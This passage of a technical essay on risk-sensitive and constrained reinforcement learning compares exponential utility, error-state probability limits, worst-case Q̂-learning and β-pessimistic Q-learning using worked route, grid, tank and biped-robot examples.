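The last term is never negative and equals zero at q = q*. So q* is nature's best choice, and it leaves the agent with exactly the certain equivalent. On the short route, nature raises the probability of delay from 0.1 per cent to these values:

| θ | Nature's probability of delay | Average time (minutes) | Nature's payment (minutes) | Certain equivalent (minutes) |
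|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 10.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.05 | 8.3% | 17.4 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 90.1 | 58.0 | 32.1 |

In the long-run example with clustered rewards, nature at θ = 1 has an 86 per cent chance of ending a run of 2s at each step and a 0.2 per cent chance of ending a run of zeros. The true probability is 10 per cent in both cases.

This identity changes the distribution of the whole return. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that nature can produce the same change one step at a time in tasks with finitely many steps and no discounting. Minimising the expected exponential of total cost selects the same action in every state as a robust decision process in which nature alters the transition probabilities at each step and incurs a penalty for the divergence each time. The paper gives the weight on this penalty as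 θ, but it should be 1/θ, because greater risk aversion should make the penalty smaller. The online lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* have 1/θ.

The equivalence means that one formula covers both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one driver knows that the chance of delay is 0.001 and is risk-averse with θ = 0.05. A second driver is risk-neutral but distrusts that figure, so she plans for the worst alternative probability, subject to a penalty of 20 minutes per unit of divergence from 0.001. Both drivers make the same choices. Osogami's interest in the equivalence was partly practical. Robust problems can be hard to solve and often give policies that are too conservative, whereas the exponential recursion is quick to compute. But the equivalence can't by itself make a policy less conservative, because the two problems have the same solution.

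An ordinary uncertainty set puts a fixed limit on how much nature can change the model's probabilities, with no penalty for changes within that limit. Osogami shows that one such set corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), applied at each step to the worst fraction α of cases. In that set, nature can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. With α at 1 per cent, the chance of a delay can rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent, so the short route takes 19 minutes on average. The exponential criterion has no such cap. If the worst possible run has probability p, nature can make it certain for a penalty of (1/θ) log(1/p), which falls to zero as θ grows. But nature can't introduce an outcome that has probability zero in the model, so no value of θ protects the agent against an event the designer left out.

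### The link to robust control

Control engineers also arrived at this game, by studying linear-quadratic problems. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and normally distributed noise, and the costs are quadratic. Jacobson solved such a problem with an exponential criterion in 1973.

One step is enough to show how the solution works. A vehicle is x metres off its line, the controller shifts it by a, and the wind shifts it by a further w, which has mean zero and variance σ². The cost is ½a² + ½(x + a + w)². A risk-neutral controller picks a = −x/2 and removes half the error, whatever the variance of the wind. Under the exponential criterion, nature can shift the mean of the wind by w for a payment of w²/(2θσ²), because that is the divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance, divided by θ. Nature's best shift turns the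 cost of the remaining error into ½(x + a)²/(1 − θσ²), apart from a constant, and the controller's best reply is

a = −x/(2 − θσ²)

At θσ² = 0.5 the controller removes two thirds of the error, and as θσ² approaches 1 it removes nearly all of it. When θσ² is 1 or more, the expected exponential is infinite for every action. A more cautious controller acts more forcefully here, unlike the investor who never buys a stock.

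Because the game penalizes nature in proportion to the square of the disturbance, the solution has a guarantee that doesn't depend on probability. If the system starts on its line, the total of the squared errors and actions is never more than 1/(θσ²) times the total of the squared disturbances, whatever the disturbances are. H-infinity control, a branch of robust control from the 1980s, is the design of controllers that meet bounds of this type. Glover and Doyle showed in 1988 that, over an infinite horizon, the exponential-utility controller is one of those that satisfy an H-infinity bound. A larger θ gives a tighter bound, up to the point where no controller can meet it.

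### Discounting makes the agent bolder about the future

With a discount factor γ, the exponential contains θ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), so the reward at step t has an effective risk coefficient of θγᵗ. Discounting multiplies the mean of a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ but its variance by γ²ᵗ. To the agent today, a distant gamble is a small one, and a small gamble hardly calls for caution. The Bellman equation has to keep track of the falling coefficient:

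V(s, θ) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θγ V(s′, θγ)) }

The value at θ depends on the value at θγ, which depends on the value at θγ², and so on. The best action in a state can therefore change with time, even though the task stays the same. Jaquette proved this in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976), and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through his example.

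Every other step the agent chooses between two gambles. The bold one pays 0 or 4 at even odds, for an average of 2. The safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.4. With γ = ½ and θ = 1, the certain equivalents at the first three choices are:

| Step | Effective coefficient | Bold gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
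| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

The best plan takes the safer gamble at the first step and the bold one at every later step. Its average return is 2.07, against 2.67 for the risk-neutral policy, so caution lowers the average return by 0.60. The plan is also inconsistent over time, because an agent that reaches step 2 and replans with θ = 1 will choose the safer gamble again.

Jaquette also stated that some optimal policy is always ultimately stationary, meaning it stops changing after a certain step. In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) found several steps of his proof difficult to verify and gave a new proof for finitely many states and actions. They show that for each discount factor γ, there is a range of θ near zero in which a single unchanging policy is optimal. The effective coefficient θγᵗ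 eventually enters this range from any starting value. The upper end of the range can jump when γ changes slightly, so the length of the cautious phase may be sensitive to γ.

Other work from 2026 uses the fading coefficient in computation. Moghimi and colleagues prove a performance bound for an agent that follows its risk preferences up to a chosen horizon and is risk-neutral after it. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, start N steps ahead with a crude bound on the remaining cost and work backwards, using each step's coefficient. Discounting shrinks everything beyond step N geometrically, so the N needed for an error of ε grows only as log(1/ε). The cautious phase can still be long. The effective coefficient takes 44 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial value when γ = 0.9, but 459 steps when γ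 = 0.99.

Porteus had proposed a different remedy in 1975, which is to keep θ fixed at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θV(s′)) }

This recursive criterion always has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, but it differs from the direct criterion. In Jaquette's example it selects the safer gamble at every choice, which raises the amount lost to caution from 0.60 to 0.80. Thoppe and colleagues, whose learning algorithms use the recursive criterion, state a theorem that the two criteria give a fixed policy the same value. The theorem requires the average of a power to equal the power of the average, which is false in general. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with three of the same authors, acknowledges that the two criteria can rank policies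 differently. At the same θ, the recursive criterion never gives a fixed policy a higher value than the direct criterion does.

Naskar and colleagues also report a bound on the difference for tasks with non-negative rewards that every policy eventually finishes. After a rescaling of θ, the best expected exponentials under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is the longest expected time to finish. These exponentials lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if K is well below 1/(1 − γ). For a task of 20 steps, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 but 2 at γ = 0.9, which is more than the largest possible difference.

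In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step, −30 for a fall and a discount factor of 0.9. The row next to the cliff is the shortest route, but the agent has a 2 per cent chance of slipping at each step there and no chance of slipping in the top row. Over ten training runs, the risk-neutral learner favoured the row by the cliff, as did one of the two exponential learners at θ = 0.0001. At θ = 10, both exponential learners favoured routes farther away. The bound doesn't cover this task, because its rewards are negative. The two values of θ are also extreme. At θ = 0.0001, a loss of 30 changes the exponential by only 0.3 per cent, so the agent is almost risk-neutral. At θ = 10, an outcome with a probability of 2 per cent counts almost as if it were certain, since (1/θ) log(1/p) is only 0.39. The experiment therefore compares an almost risk-neutral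 agent with one that is close to following Heger's criterion, and doesn't test the moderate caution that designers normally want from an exponential.

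## What if risk means the probability of entering an error state?

The worst-case and exponential-utility criteria both measure risk using the return. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, instead defined risk as the probability that the system ever enters an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) use the same definition in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. The 2005 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and Geibel and Wysotzki think it inappropriate for the return to also account for an explosion that could kill people.

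### Why the return is a poor guide to danger

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the run. An agent that heads straight for an error state earns 0 almost every time, so its return has hardly any variance. Geibel and Wysotzki found in their grid experiment that running into the error states as fast as possible gave no higher variance than running to the goals. The worst outcome is also a poor measure of this risk if an accident can happen under every policy, because all policies then have the same worst return.

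The obvious remedy is a large negative reward for errors. An agent will then tend to avoid them, but the designer still doesn't know how often they will happen, because that also depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a 100-minute trip on the short route counts as an error and carries a penalty equivalent to another 910 minutes. If the long route takes 20 minutes, the driver accepts the short one as long as the chance of a delay is below 1 per cent. If the long route takes 40 minutes, the driver accepts a chance of up to 3 per cent under the same penalty.

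Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the requirement, so the designer has to find the right one by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, and it takes seven training runs to find a coefficient that achieves this without removing too many.

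### A probability that behaves like a value

Error states are terminal, so a run can enter at most one. The risk of a state s under policy π is

ρ(s) = P(the run ever enters an error state | start in s and follow π)

To learn this number, the agent records a cost of 1 if the run ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. The total cost of a run is then either 1 or 0, and its average is the probability that it is 1. Risk is therefore a second value function, with costs in place of rewards and a discount factor of 1. It satisfies

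ρ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ρ(s′)

where ρ is 1 in error states and 0 in safe terminal states. An agent can estimate it from observed steps, just as it estimates the average return.

Discounting the cost would understate the risk. In the two-state example of Thoppe and colleagues, an agent that always takes the risky action has a risk of 1 if the bad state counts as an error. With a discount factor of 0.9, its average discounted cost is less than 0.1, so a 10 per cent limit would allow a policy that is certain to enter the error state.

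The undiscounted probability has the opposite drawback in tasks that never end. Any policy with a fixed chance of error at each step, however small, has a risk of 1. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest that a discounted risk may be more natural for such tasks. The discounted risk is the probability of an error if the task also has a 1 − γ chance of stopping safely at each step.

The designer chooses a limit ω, and the agent has to solve

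maximise over π the average of V(s) over starting states s, subject to ρ(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s

Below the limit, risk has no effect on the choice of policy. If ω is 5 per cent, a policy with a risk of 4 per cent beats one with a risk of 0.01 per cent even if its average return is only slightly higher. The limit also applies to every starting state, so a policy is ruled out if its risk exceeds ω from a single unlikely one, much as a single unlikely outcome can rule out a policy under the worst-case criterion.

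### Searching for the right weight

The learning algorithm keeps two estimates for each state and action: Q for the return and Q̄ for the risk. The agent compares actions by a weighted difference,

Q_ξ(s, a) = ξQ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

where the weight ξ is zero or more. Suppose the agent moves from s to s′, receives reward r and incurs error cost r̄. It finds the action a* with the highest Q_ξ in s′, breaking ties by the higher Q, and makes two corrections with step size α:

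Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

Q̄(s, a) ← Q̄(s, a) + α [ r̄ + Q̄(s′, a*) − Q̄(s, a) ]

Both corrections use the same next action, so Q and Q̄ estimate the return and risk of the same policy. If each used its own best action, Q would estimate the return of a policy that maximizes return, while Q̄ would estimate the risk of a policy that minimizes risk, and there might be no single policy with both that return and that risk.

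The agent starts with ξ = 0, where the return only breaks ties, so it learns a policy with minimum risk. If even that policy exceeds the risk limit ω, the agent has found no acceptable solution. Otherwise it raises ξ in small steps, learning again from its existing estimates each time, until the risk in some starting state exceeds ω. It then keeps the last policy that met the limit.

The search starts with the long route. The short route saves 9.91 minutes on average and has a risk of 0.001, so it scores better once 9.91ξ exceeds 0.001, which happens when ξ is about 0.0001. The driver then switches to the short route if ω is at least 0.001. Otherwise, the search stops and the driver stays on the long route.

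When the return and the risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ leads to the same policy as a penalty of 1/ξ for each error. The driver's switch corresponds to a penalty of about 9,910 minutes. So Geibel and Wysotzki still use a penalty in such cases, but they measure the resulting risk and lower the penalty as far as the risk limit allows.

This search can make a policy more cautious than the limit requires. For example, a third road might take 16 minutes on average and have a 0.05 per cent chance of an error. If ω is 0.05 per cent, this road meets the limit and is four minutes faster than the long route. But no value of ξ selects it, because the long route scores best for small ξ and the short one for larger ξ. The algorithm therefore keeps the long route. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can only find solutions on the convex envelope of the possible trade-offs.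 The third road lies off that envelope.

A driver who tosses a fair coin to choose between the short and long routes does better still, with a risk of 0.05 per cent and an average of about 15 minutes. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that optimal policies for constrained problems are generally random and can change over time. They consider only fixed, deterministic policies, to make the method efficient and the agent's behaviour predictable. Predictability matters to a passenger who does not want the risk of a trip to be zero or 0.1 per cent depending on a coin toss.

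The efficiency argument is weaker when the model is known. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that the best random policy under a limit on average cost is efficient to compute, but the best deterministic one is NP-hard to find, so no known method is fast on every large problem. It also gives a fast method for finding approximate solutions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) links the need for randomness to having several constraints, but the coin-tossing driver has only one. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on filtering out unsafe actions, also gives an example with one cost limit in which the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability.

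### What Geibel and Wysotzki could prove

For a fixed ξ and finitely many states, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence to the best weighted policy if the return and the risk have the same discount factor. The combination ξr − r̄ is then an ordinary reward, so the existing theory of Q-learning applies. Since the true risk needs a discount factor of 1, the return must be undiscounted too. Convergence is then guaranteed if every policy eventually ends the run, or if at least one policy does and all those that don't have infinite cost.

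If the return is discounted and the risk is not, they only conjecture convergence, and only for tasks in which the agent can never revisit a state. Even then the resulting policy may not be the best. In other tasks the estimates may oscillate.

In a plan made today, a reward t steps ahead has weight ξγᵗ, while an error has weight 1 whenever it occurs. The best plan therefore calls for more caution at later steps than at the present one. When the agent reaches those steps, it applies the full weight ξ again and acts more boldly than it had planned. Discounted exponential utility has the opposite effect, with plans that call for bolder action at later steps.

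Geibel and Wysotzki propose discounting the risk during learning and using the undiscounted risk only to decide when to stop raising ξ. This restores convergence for a fixed ξ, but no proof covers the search over ξ, which can end with a suboptimal policy that meets the risk limit. If neural networks replace the tables, learning is not guaranteed to converge even for a fixed ξ.

### A small grid with a dangerous edge

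The first experiment uses a grid of 6 × 6 fields. The 11 fields along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the opposite corner, and the other is right beside the error states, in the second row and column. The agent chooses one of four directions, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the other three. Reaching a goal earns 1, all other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9. Entering an error state ends the run but carries no other penalty. The limit ω is 0.13 from every starting field.

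| Policy | Mean value | Fields from which the agent heads for the nearer goal to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk (ξ = 0) | 0.442 | 2 |
| Learned compromise (ξ = 0.64) | not given | 5 |
| Maximum value | 0.46 | 9 |

The maximum-value policy exceeds the limit in two fields. From these, the agent travels three steps alongside the error states to reach the goal near them. The learned policy takes a safer route from both fields. Even the minimum-risk policy has a mean value only 0.018 below the best, a loss of about 4 per cent, so caution sacrifices little value in this experiment.

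The limit is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of the risk. The published policy seems to exceed the limit slightly in the field two steps above the nearer goal, although Geibel and Wysotzki report that the learned policy meets it everywhere outside the error states. From that field, the policy takes two successive steps along the edge. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, each step has a 7 per cent chance of a slip into an error state. The two steps together give a risk of 0.07 + 0.79 × 0.07 ≈ 0.125, and slips that prolong the trip raise it to at least 0.135.

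A worst-case agent cannot rank these policies. Since the agent can slip in any direction, every policy may lead into an error state, and the worst return is always 0. Penalizing errors wouldn't help, because the worst run under every policy would still go straight to the nearest error state.

### Controlling a feed tank

The second experiment is closer to a real application. A tank collects liquid from two random inflows and feeds a distillation column, which works best if the outflow stays at 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. At each step the agent picks one of 21 outflow rates from 0.55 to 1.05, and the reward is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The average inflow starts at 1.8, drops to 0.2 and rises again to 1.2. Inflows at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, so a run that starts with too much liquid usually continues that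 way.

Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 by numerical optimisation, using the known equation for the tank level and assuming normally distributed inflows. Their solution is a schedule of outflows fixed in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that uses the time and the current level, and another that, like the schedule, does not use the level. They trained each controller ten times and tested every learned policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation for a permitted risk of 20 or 10 per cent; lower is better.

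| Method | Sees the tank level? | ω = 0.2 | ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned controller | yes | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Learned schedule | no | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

When the learned controller observes the level, its deviation is 38 per cent lower than Li and colleagues' at the looser limit and 59 per cent lower at the tighter one. Much of this advantage probably comes from the extra information. When neither method observes the level, the learned controller's deviation is 15 per cent lower at the looser limit but 29 per cent higher at the tighter one. Geibel and Wysotzki make a good case that their method can learn a useful controller without the equations, but the results don't show that it finds better schedules than numerical optimisation.

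Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a harder version in which the concentrations of two substances follow a distribution with two peaks and have to stay within limits. The method of Li and colleagues doesn't apply there. The lowest risk the learning agent reached was 6.2 per cent, so a designer who demanded 5 per cent would have got no policy. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that more information about the inflows would lower this figure.

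Caution also increases the deviation in the main version. A constant outflow of 0.8 gives a deviation of zero, so the deviations in the table are due entirely to caution. For the controller that sees the level, halving the permitted risk from 20 to 10 per cent multiplies the deviation by about 2.6. It is still small in practice. A total of 0.02, spread evenly over 16 steps, means that the outflow typically differs from its target by about 4 per cent.

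The constant outflow is also dangerous. With average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in the first four steps, just below the upper limit of 0.75, so slightly more inflow than average pushes it over. Yet the return is 0, the highest possible, in every run, so any criterion based on the return ranks the constant outflow best, however risk-averse the criterion is.

Geibel and Wysotzki confirmed this with Mihatsch and Neuneier's learning method, which has a parameter that makes an agent seek or avoid risk. The agent learned to hold the outflow at 0.8, and changing the parameter made no real difference to the probability of a violation. In this task the risk-averse criterion did not make the agent cautious, although such criteria are usually criticized for making agents too cautious.

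The comparison is a little unfair because the return included no penalty for violations. With a penalty, an exponential-utility agent would start to avoid violations, but a worst-case agent would not. Normally distributed inflows have no upper bound, so every policy can violate the limits, and the worst-case agent has to treat the penalty as unavoidable. It would still choose an outflow of 0.8, which avoids any further loss. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the worst-case criterion on tasks like this than against return-based criteria in general.

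### Constrained decision processes today

The error-state problem is a special case of a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman's 1999 book set out in general form. In a constrained process, the agent maximises its average return while keeping the average of a separate cumulative cost below a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues call this framework the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, and cite Geibel and Wysotzki for the case in which the cost is the probability of failure.

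Many current algorithms adjust a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the policy is still learning:

λ ← max[ 0, λ + β(average cost − d) ]

where β is a step size. The penalty rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. It plays the role of 1/ξ, but Geibel and Wysotzki start with the safest policy and move towards the limit, whereas λ usually starts at zero. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that an agent can break the constraint during training if λ is too small and may learn slowly if it is too large.

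An adjustable multiplier makes the limit easier to meet. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of the fixed penalties they tried brought the average close to 70 per cent, but the adjustable multiplier did for a wide range of step sizes.

Several recent papers still constrain the probability itself. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the undiscounted probability of reaching an error state with no time limit, as Geibel and Wysotzki did. *RECREG* (2026) maximises reward while keeping the probability of safety above a threshold, and covers safety rules about sequences of events as well as single states. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims convergence to locally optimal policies when the agent must reach a target and avoid danger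 with a given probability. It uses a lower bound on that probability, so its policies may be safer than the designer required.

According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), most standard software limits a cumulative cost instead. If unsafe states don't end the run, a cost of 1 per unsafe step counts the unsafe steps. The average number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a limit on the average guarantees the same limit on the probability, but it can be much stricter. For example, a robot that makes 50 decisions per second might leave the safe region for a tenth of a second, or five steps, in one episode out of 100. The probability of a violation is then 1 per cent, but the average is 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. To bring that average down to 0.01, the robot would have to limit such lapses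 to one episode in 500.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) encountered this trade-off in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory covers a direct limit on the probability of leaving the safe region. In practice, a signal that recorded only whether a whole episode was safe tended to stall learning, possibly because it gave the agent so little information. They switched to a per-step cost that also rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region, which is more conservative than the original limit.

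In Mestres and colleagues' walking task, the constrained policy had far fewer violations than ordinary training and, despite the extra caution, eventually earned a comparable reward. For squatting, ordinary training with a penalty did about as well as their method if the penalty had the right weight. But that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In the drone experiment, larger penalties made ordinary training unstable.

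## Why does planning for the worst outcome give up so much?

The worst-case driver takes the long route because the short one might take 100 minutes, and loses an average of 9.91 minutes per trip. The worst-case criterion can produce losses like this in three separate ways: it doesn't account for how likely an outcome is, it adds up bad luck over a long task, and it cannot rank policies that share the same worst outcome. Q̂-learning has the further weakness that an estimate never recovers once it has fallen.

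### Rarer dangers, same detour

Suppose engineers improve the short route so that the chance of a 100-minute trip falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The worst-case driver still takes the long route. This now adds 10 minutes per trip on average, up from 9.91, but avoids only a millionth as many delays. Drivers spend about 19,000 extra years on the road for each delay they avoid, up from 165 hours.

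Making a delay on the short route less likely does not change the driver's choice unless the delay becomes impossible. The driver would then switch routes and save ten minutes per trip. The decision therefore depends on whether the probability of a delay is zero or just tiny, and experience alone cannot settle that. After a million trips without a delay, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is still about three in a million.

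The criterion also doesn't limit how much the driver may give up. If the long route took 99 minutes, the worst-case driver would still take it and lose almost 89 minutes per trip.

### A delay on every leg

Suppose a trip has ten legs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a 10-minute delay. The average total delay is one minute, and nine trips in ten have no delay. A total above 20 minutes requires at least three delayed legs, which happens about once in 9,000 trips. The worst-case driver plans for a 100-minute delay, although the probability that all ten legs are delayed is 10⁻²⁰. To avoid these delays, the driver would accept a detour that added 99 minutes to every trip.

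The driver gives up no more per leg than on a single-leg trip, where the driver would accept a detour of up to 10 minutes. But a 10-minute delay happens on one in a hundred such trips, so allowing for it is at least understandable. As the number of legs grows, the worst total grows in proportion, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root. The worst total is 31 standard deviations above the mean over ten legs, and about 315 over a thousand.

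These figures depend heavily on the delays being independent. If one snowstorm delays all ten legs, and such storms come on one day in a hundred, the average delay is still one minute, but the probability of a 100-minute delay is 1 per cent. The worst-case driver makes the same choice in both cases, but with snowstorms the choice guards against a delay that a daily commuter would face several times a year. The inflows in the feed-tank experiment were correlated in a similar way. A designer who doesn't know whether failures tend to happen together has more reason to plan for all of them at once than the figure of 10⁻²⁰ suggests.

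### When every road can end in a crash

In the slippery grid with dangerous edges, every policy had the same worst return, so the worst-case criterion ranked them all equally. Small differences elsewhere in the reward can break such a tie in favour of the more dangerous policy.

Planning for the worst outcome can reduce return by favoring the more dangerous option, because it ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose a crash is possible on every road and counts as a loss of a million minutes. One road takes 20 minutes and has one crash in a million trips. Another takes 19 minutes and has one crash in a hundred trips. On either road, the worst outcome is a crash just before arrival, so the worst losses are 1,000,020 and 1,000,019 minutes. A worst-case driver takes the second road to save one minute, although its average loss is about 10,019 minutes, compared with 21 on the first.

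Unbounded noise creates a similar problem. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution and losses grow with their strength, the worst return is minus infinity under every policy. The designer has to cut off the distribution, and the cut-off determines how cautious the policy is. Even a modest cut-off produces extreme plans over several steps. A gust of at least three standard deviations in a given direction has a probability of about one in 740. Ten consecutive gusts of that size in the same direction shift the total by at least 30 standard deviations of a single gust, or 9.5 standard deviations of the total. A shift that large has a probability of about 10⁻²¹.

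### One faulty reading

Since Q̂-learning keeps the lowest value it has ever computed, a measurement error can permanently lower an estimate. Suppose the driver's clock records one 20-minute trip on the long route as 200 minutes. The estimate for the long route falls to −200 and stays there, so the driver switches to the short route. A real 100-minute delay then lowers the short route's estimate to −100. This is still higher than −200, so the driver never switches back, although the short route's true worst case is five times as long as the long route's.

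Under ordinary Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, the same error would lower the estimate for the long route from −20 to −38, and 28 correct readings would bring it back to within a minute of the true value.

More experience makes the problem worse for Q̂-learning. If one reading in 10,000 is faulty and far too low, the chance that an estimate is still unaffected is 37 per cent after 10,000 readings and less than one in 20,000 after 100,000. The convergence proof assumes that the agent observes every reward correctly, so it doesn't cover this case. It also assumes that the system stays the same. If engineers remove the cause of the delays, the driver's estimate for the short route remains at −100.

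Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, treated the long memory as useful and modelled it on fear. Their example is someone who likes mushrooms, is poisoned once and probably never eats them again. For each state and action, their agent keeps the ordinary Q-learning average and a worst value that can only fall, as in Q̂-learning. Once the worst value drops below a set limit, the agent scores the action by a weighted mean of the two, where a "daring factor" between 0 and 1 is the weight on the Q-learning average.

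Malfaz and Salichs's agent stores the two numbers separately, so the designer can change the daring factor without retraining the agent. It also keeps the true long-term value of each action. García and Fernández object to methods that distort the stored values because this true value is then lost.

Probability still has almost no effect on the mixture, however. With a daring factor of 0.8, the short route scores 0.8 × (−10.09) + 0.2 × (−100) = −28.07, which is worse than −20, so the driver takes the long route. The driver takes the short route only if the factor is above about 0.89, and that threshold is the same to two decimal places whether the chance of a delay is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

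### Gaskett's cliff world

García and Fernández base part of their criticism of Q̂-learning on an experiment in Chris Gaskett's 2003 paper *Reinforcement learning under circumstances beyond its control*. Gaskett tested the algorithm in a stochastic cliff world, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and chance affects what happens. The agent always took the action with the highest estimated value. According to García and Fernández, it failed to reach the goal and showed "extreme pessimism" that could do more harm than good.

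A tie between actions could explain this failure. If a slip can carry the agent in any direction, all actions in a cell have the same possible successors and therefore the same worst case. The worst run from each cell goes over the cliff whichever actions the agent chooses, so the estimates contain no information about how to reach the goal. If this explanation is right, the agent might have done better in a layout with a completely safe path. Robust Q-learning guards against changes in the slip probabilities instead of against every possible slip. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) tests it on a small cliff grid.

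Gaskett proposed a milder algorithm, β-pessimistic Q-learning. It replaces the best next value in the ordinary update with a mixture of the best and the worst:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ( (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

With β = 0, this is Q-learning. García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but it differs from Heger's criterion because it takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions, while the small step size α still averages over chance. Tosatto (2018) also notes in his lecture slides, *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, that the method does not truly optimise the worst case, though he adds that it works better in practice. In the route example, β has no effect because the trip ends on arrival and there is no next action. The short route is therefore worth −10.09 for every β.

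The update protects the agent against losing control of its actions. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) make this explicit in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, for a method they call comparable to Gaskett's. They suppose that, with a given probability (which plays the role of β), an attacker takes over in the next state and chooses the action with the lowest value. The agent can prepare for attacks without experiencing one, because the update already assumes them. For a fixed attack probability, the estimates converge because a weighted average of a maximum and a minimum is a non-expansion.

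On this reading, β = 0.5 is an extreme setting. Suppose an agent walks ten steps along a cliff, and at each step an attacker has an even chance of taking over and pushing it off. The agent completes the walk about once in a thousand attempts. This fits García and Fernández's report that, with β = 0.5, Gaskett's agent was as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning but did sometimes reach the goal. With β = 0.1 the walk would succeed 35 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.01 about 90 per cent.

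Klima and colleagues tried these smaller values in a grid with puddles, where one agent controls a robot's vertical movement and another controls its horizontal movement. Each move carries a penalty of 1. Stepping into a puddle carries a penalty of 100 and returns the robot to the start. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of 6 steps. With an assumed attack probability of 1 per cent, the learned path was just as short but ran farther from the puddles. With 10 per cent, it grew to 8 steps, so the robot made two extra moves even on a run without attacks.

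In the same experiments, caution sometimes raised the average return. Klima and colleagues made every learner take a random action 10 per cent of the time during training. Even in a deterministic environment, their cautious version of Q-learning earned more reward over 100,000 episodes than the ordinary version. Ordinary Q-learning computes the value of each action as if the best actions will always follow, so the robot moves close to the danger and its random actions push it in. The cautious version would lose its advantage once the random actions stopped, unless something else could disturb the robot.

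The assumed attack probability did not have to be exact. In the puddle grid, a learner that assumed 10 per cent still did better than the unprotected methods when the true probability ranged from 2.5 to 20 per cent. The advantage was smaller in the cliff grid, which offers few alternative paths.

### A robot that kept walking

Some of the best evidence for worst-case design comes from a study in which the designer's model was wrong. *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto and Atkeson, 2002) describes controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, 0.4 metres tall and weighing 2 kilograms. Differential dynamic programming starts from a planned movement and improves it using a local approximation of the value function. The standard version assumes the model of the robot is correct. The minimax version adds an opponent that pushes on the ankle and the other joints at every step. The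 objective in both versions is to keep torque low while staying close to a reference gait and a desired speed.

Morimoto and Atkeson compared the two designs with a hand-tuned servo controller, then added joint friction that was missing from the model. The torque cost in the table is the average squared torque, in units of 0.01 (N·m)²; lower is better.

| | Hand-tuned servo | Standard design | Minimax design |
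|---|---|---|---|
| Torque cost without added friction | 7.50 | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| Torque cost with moderate friction | 8.97 | 5.23 | 5.87 |
| Steps before falling with three times as much friction | 49 | 24 | more than 1,000 |

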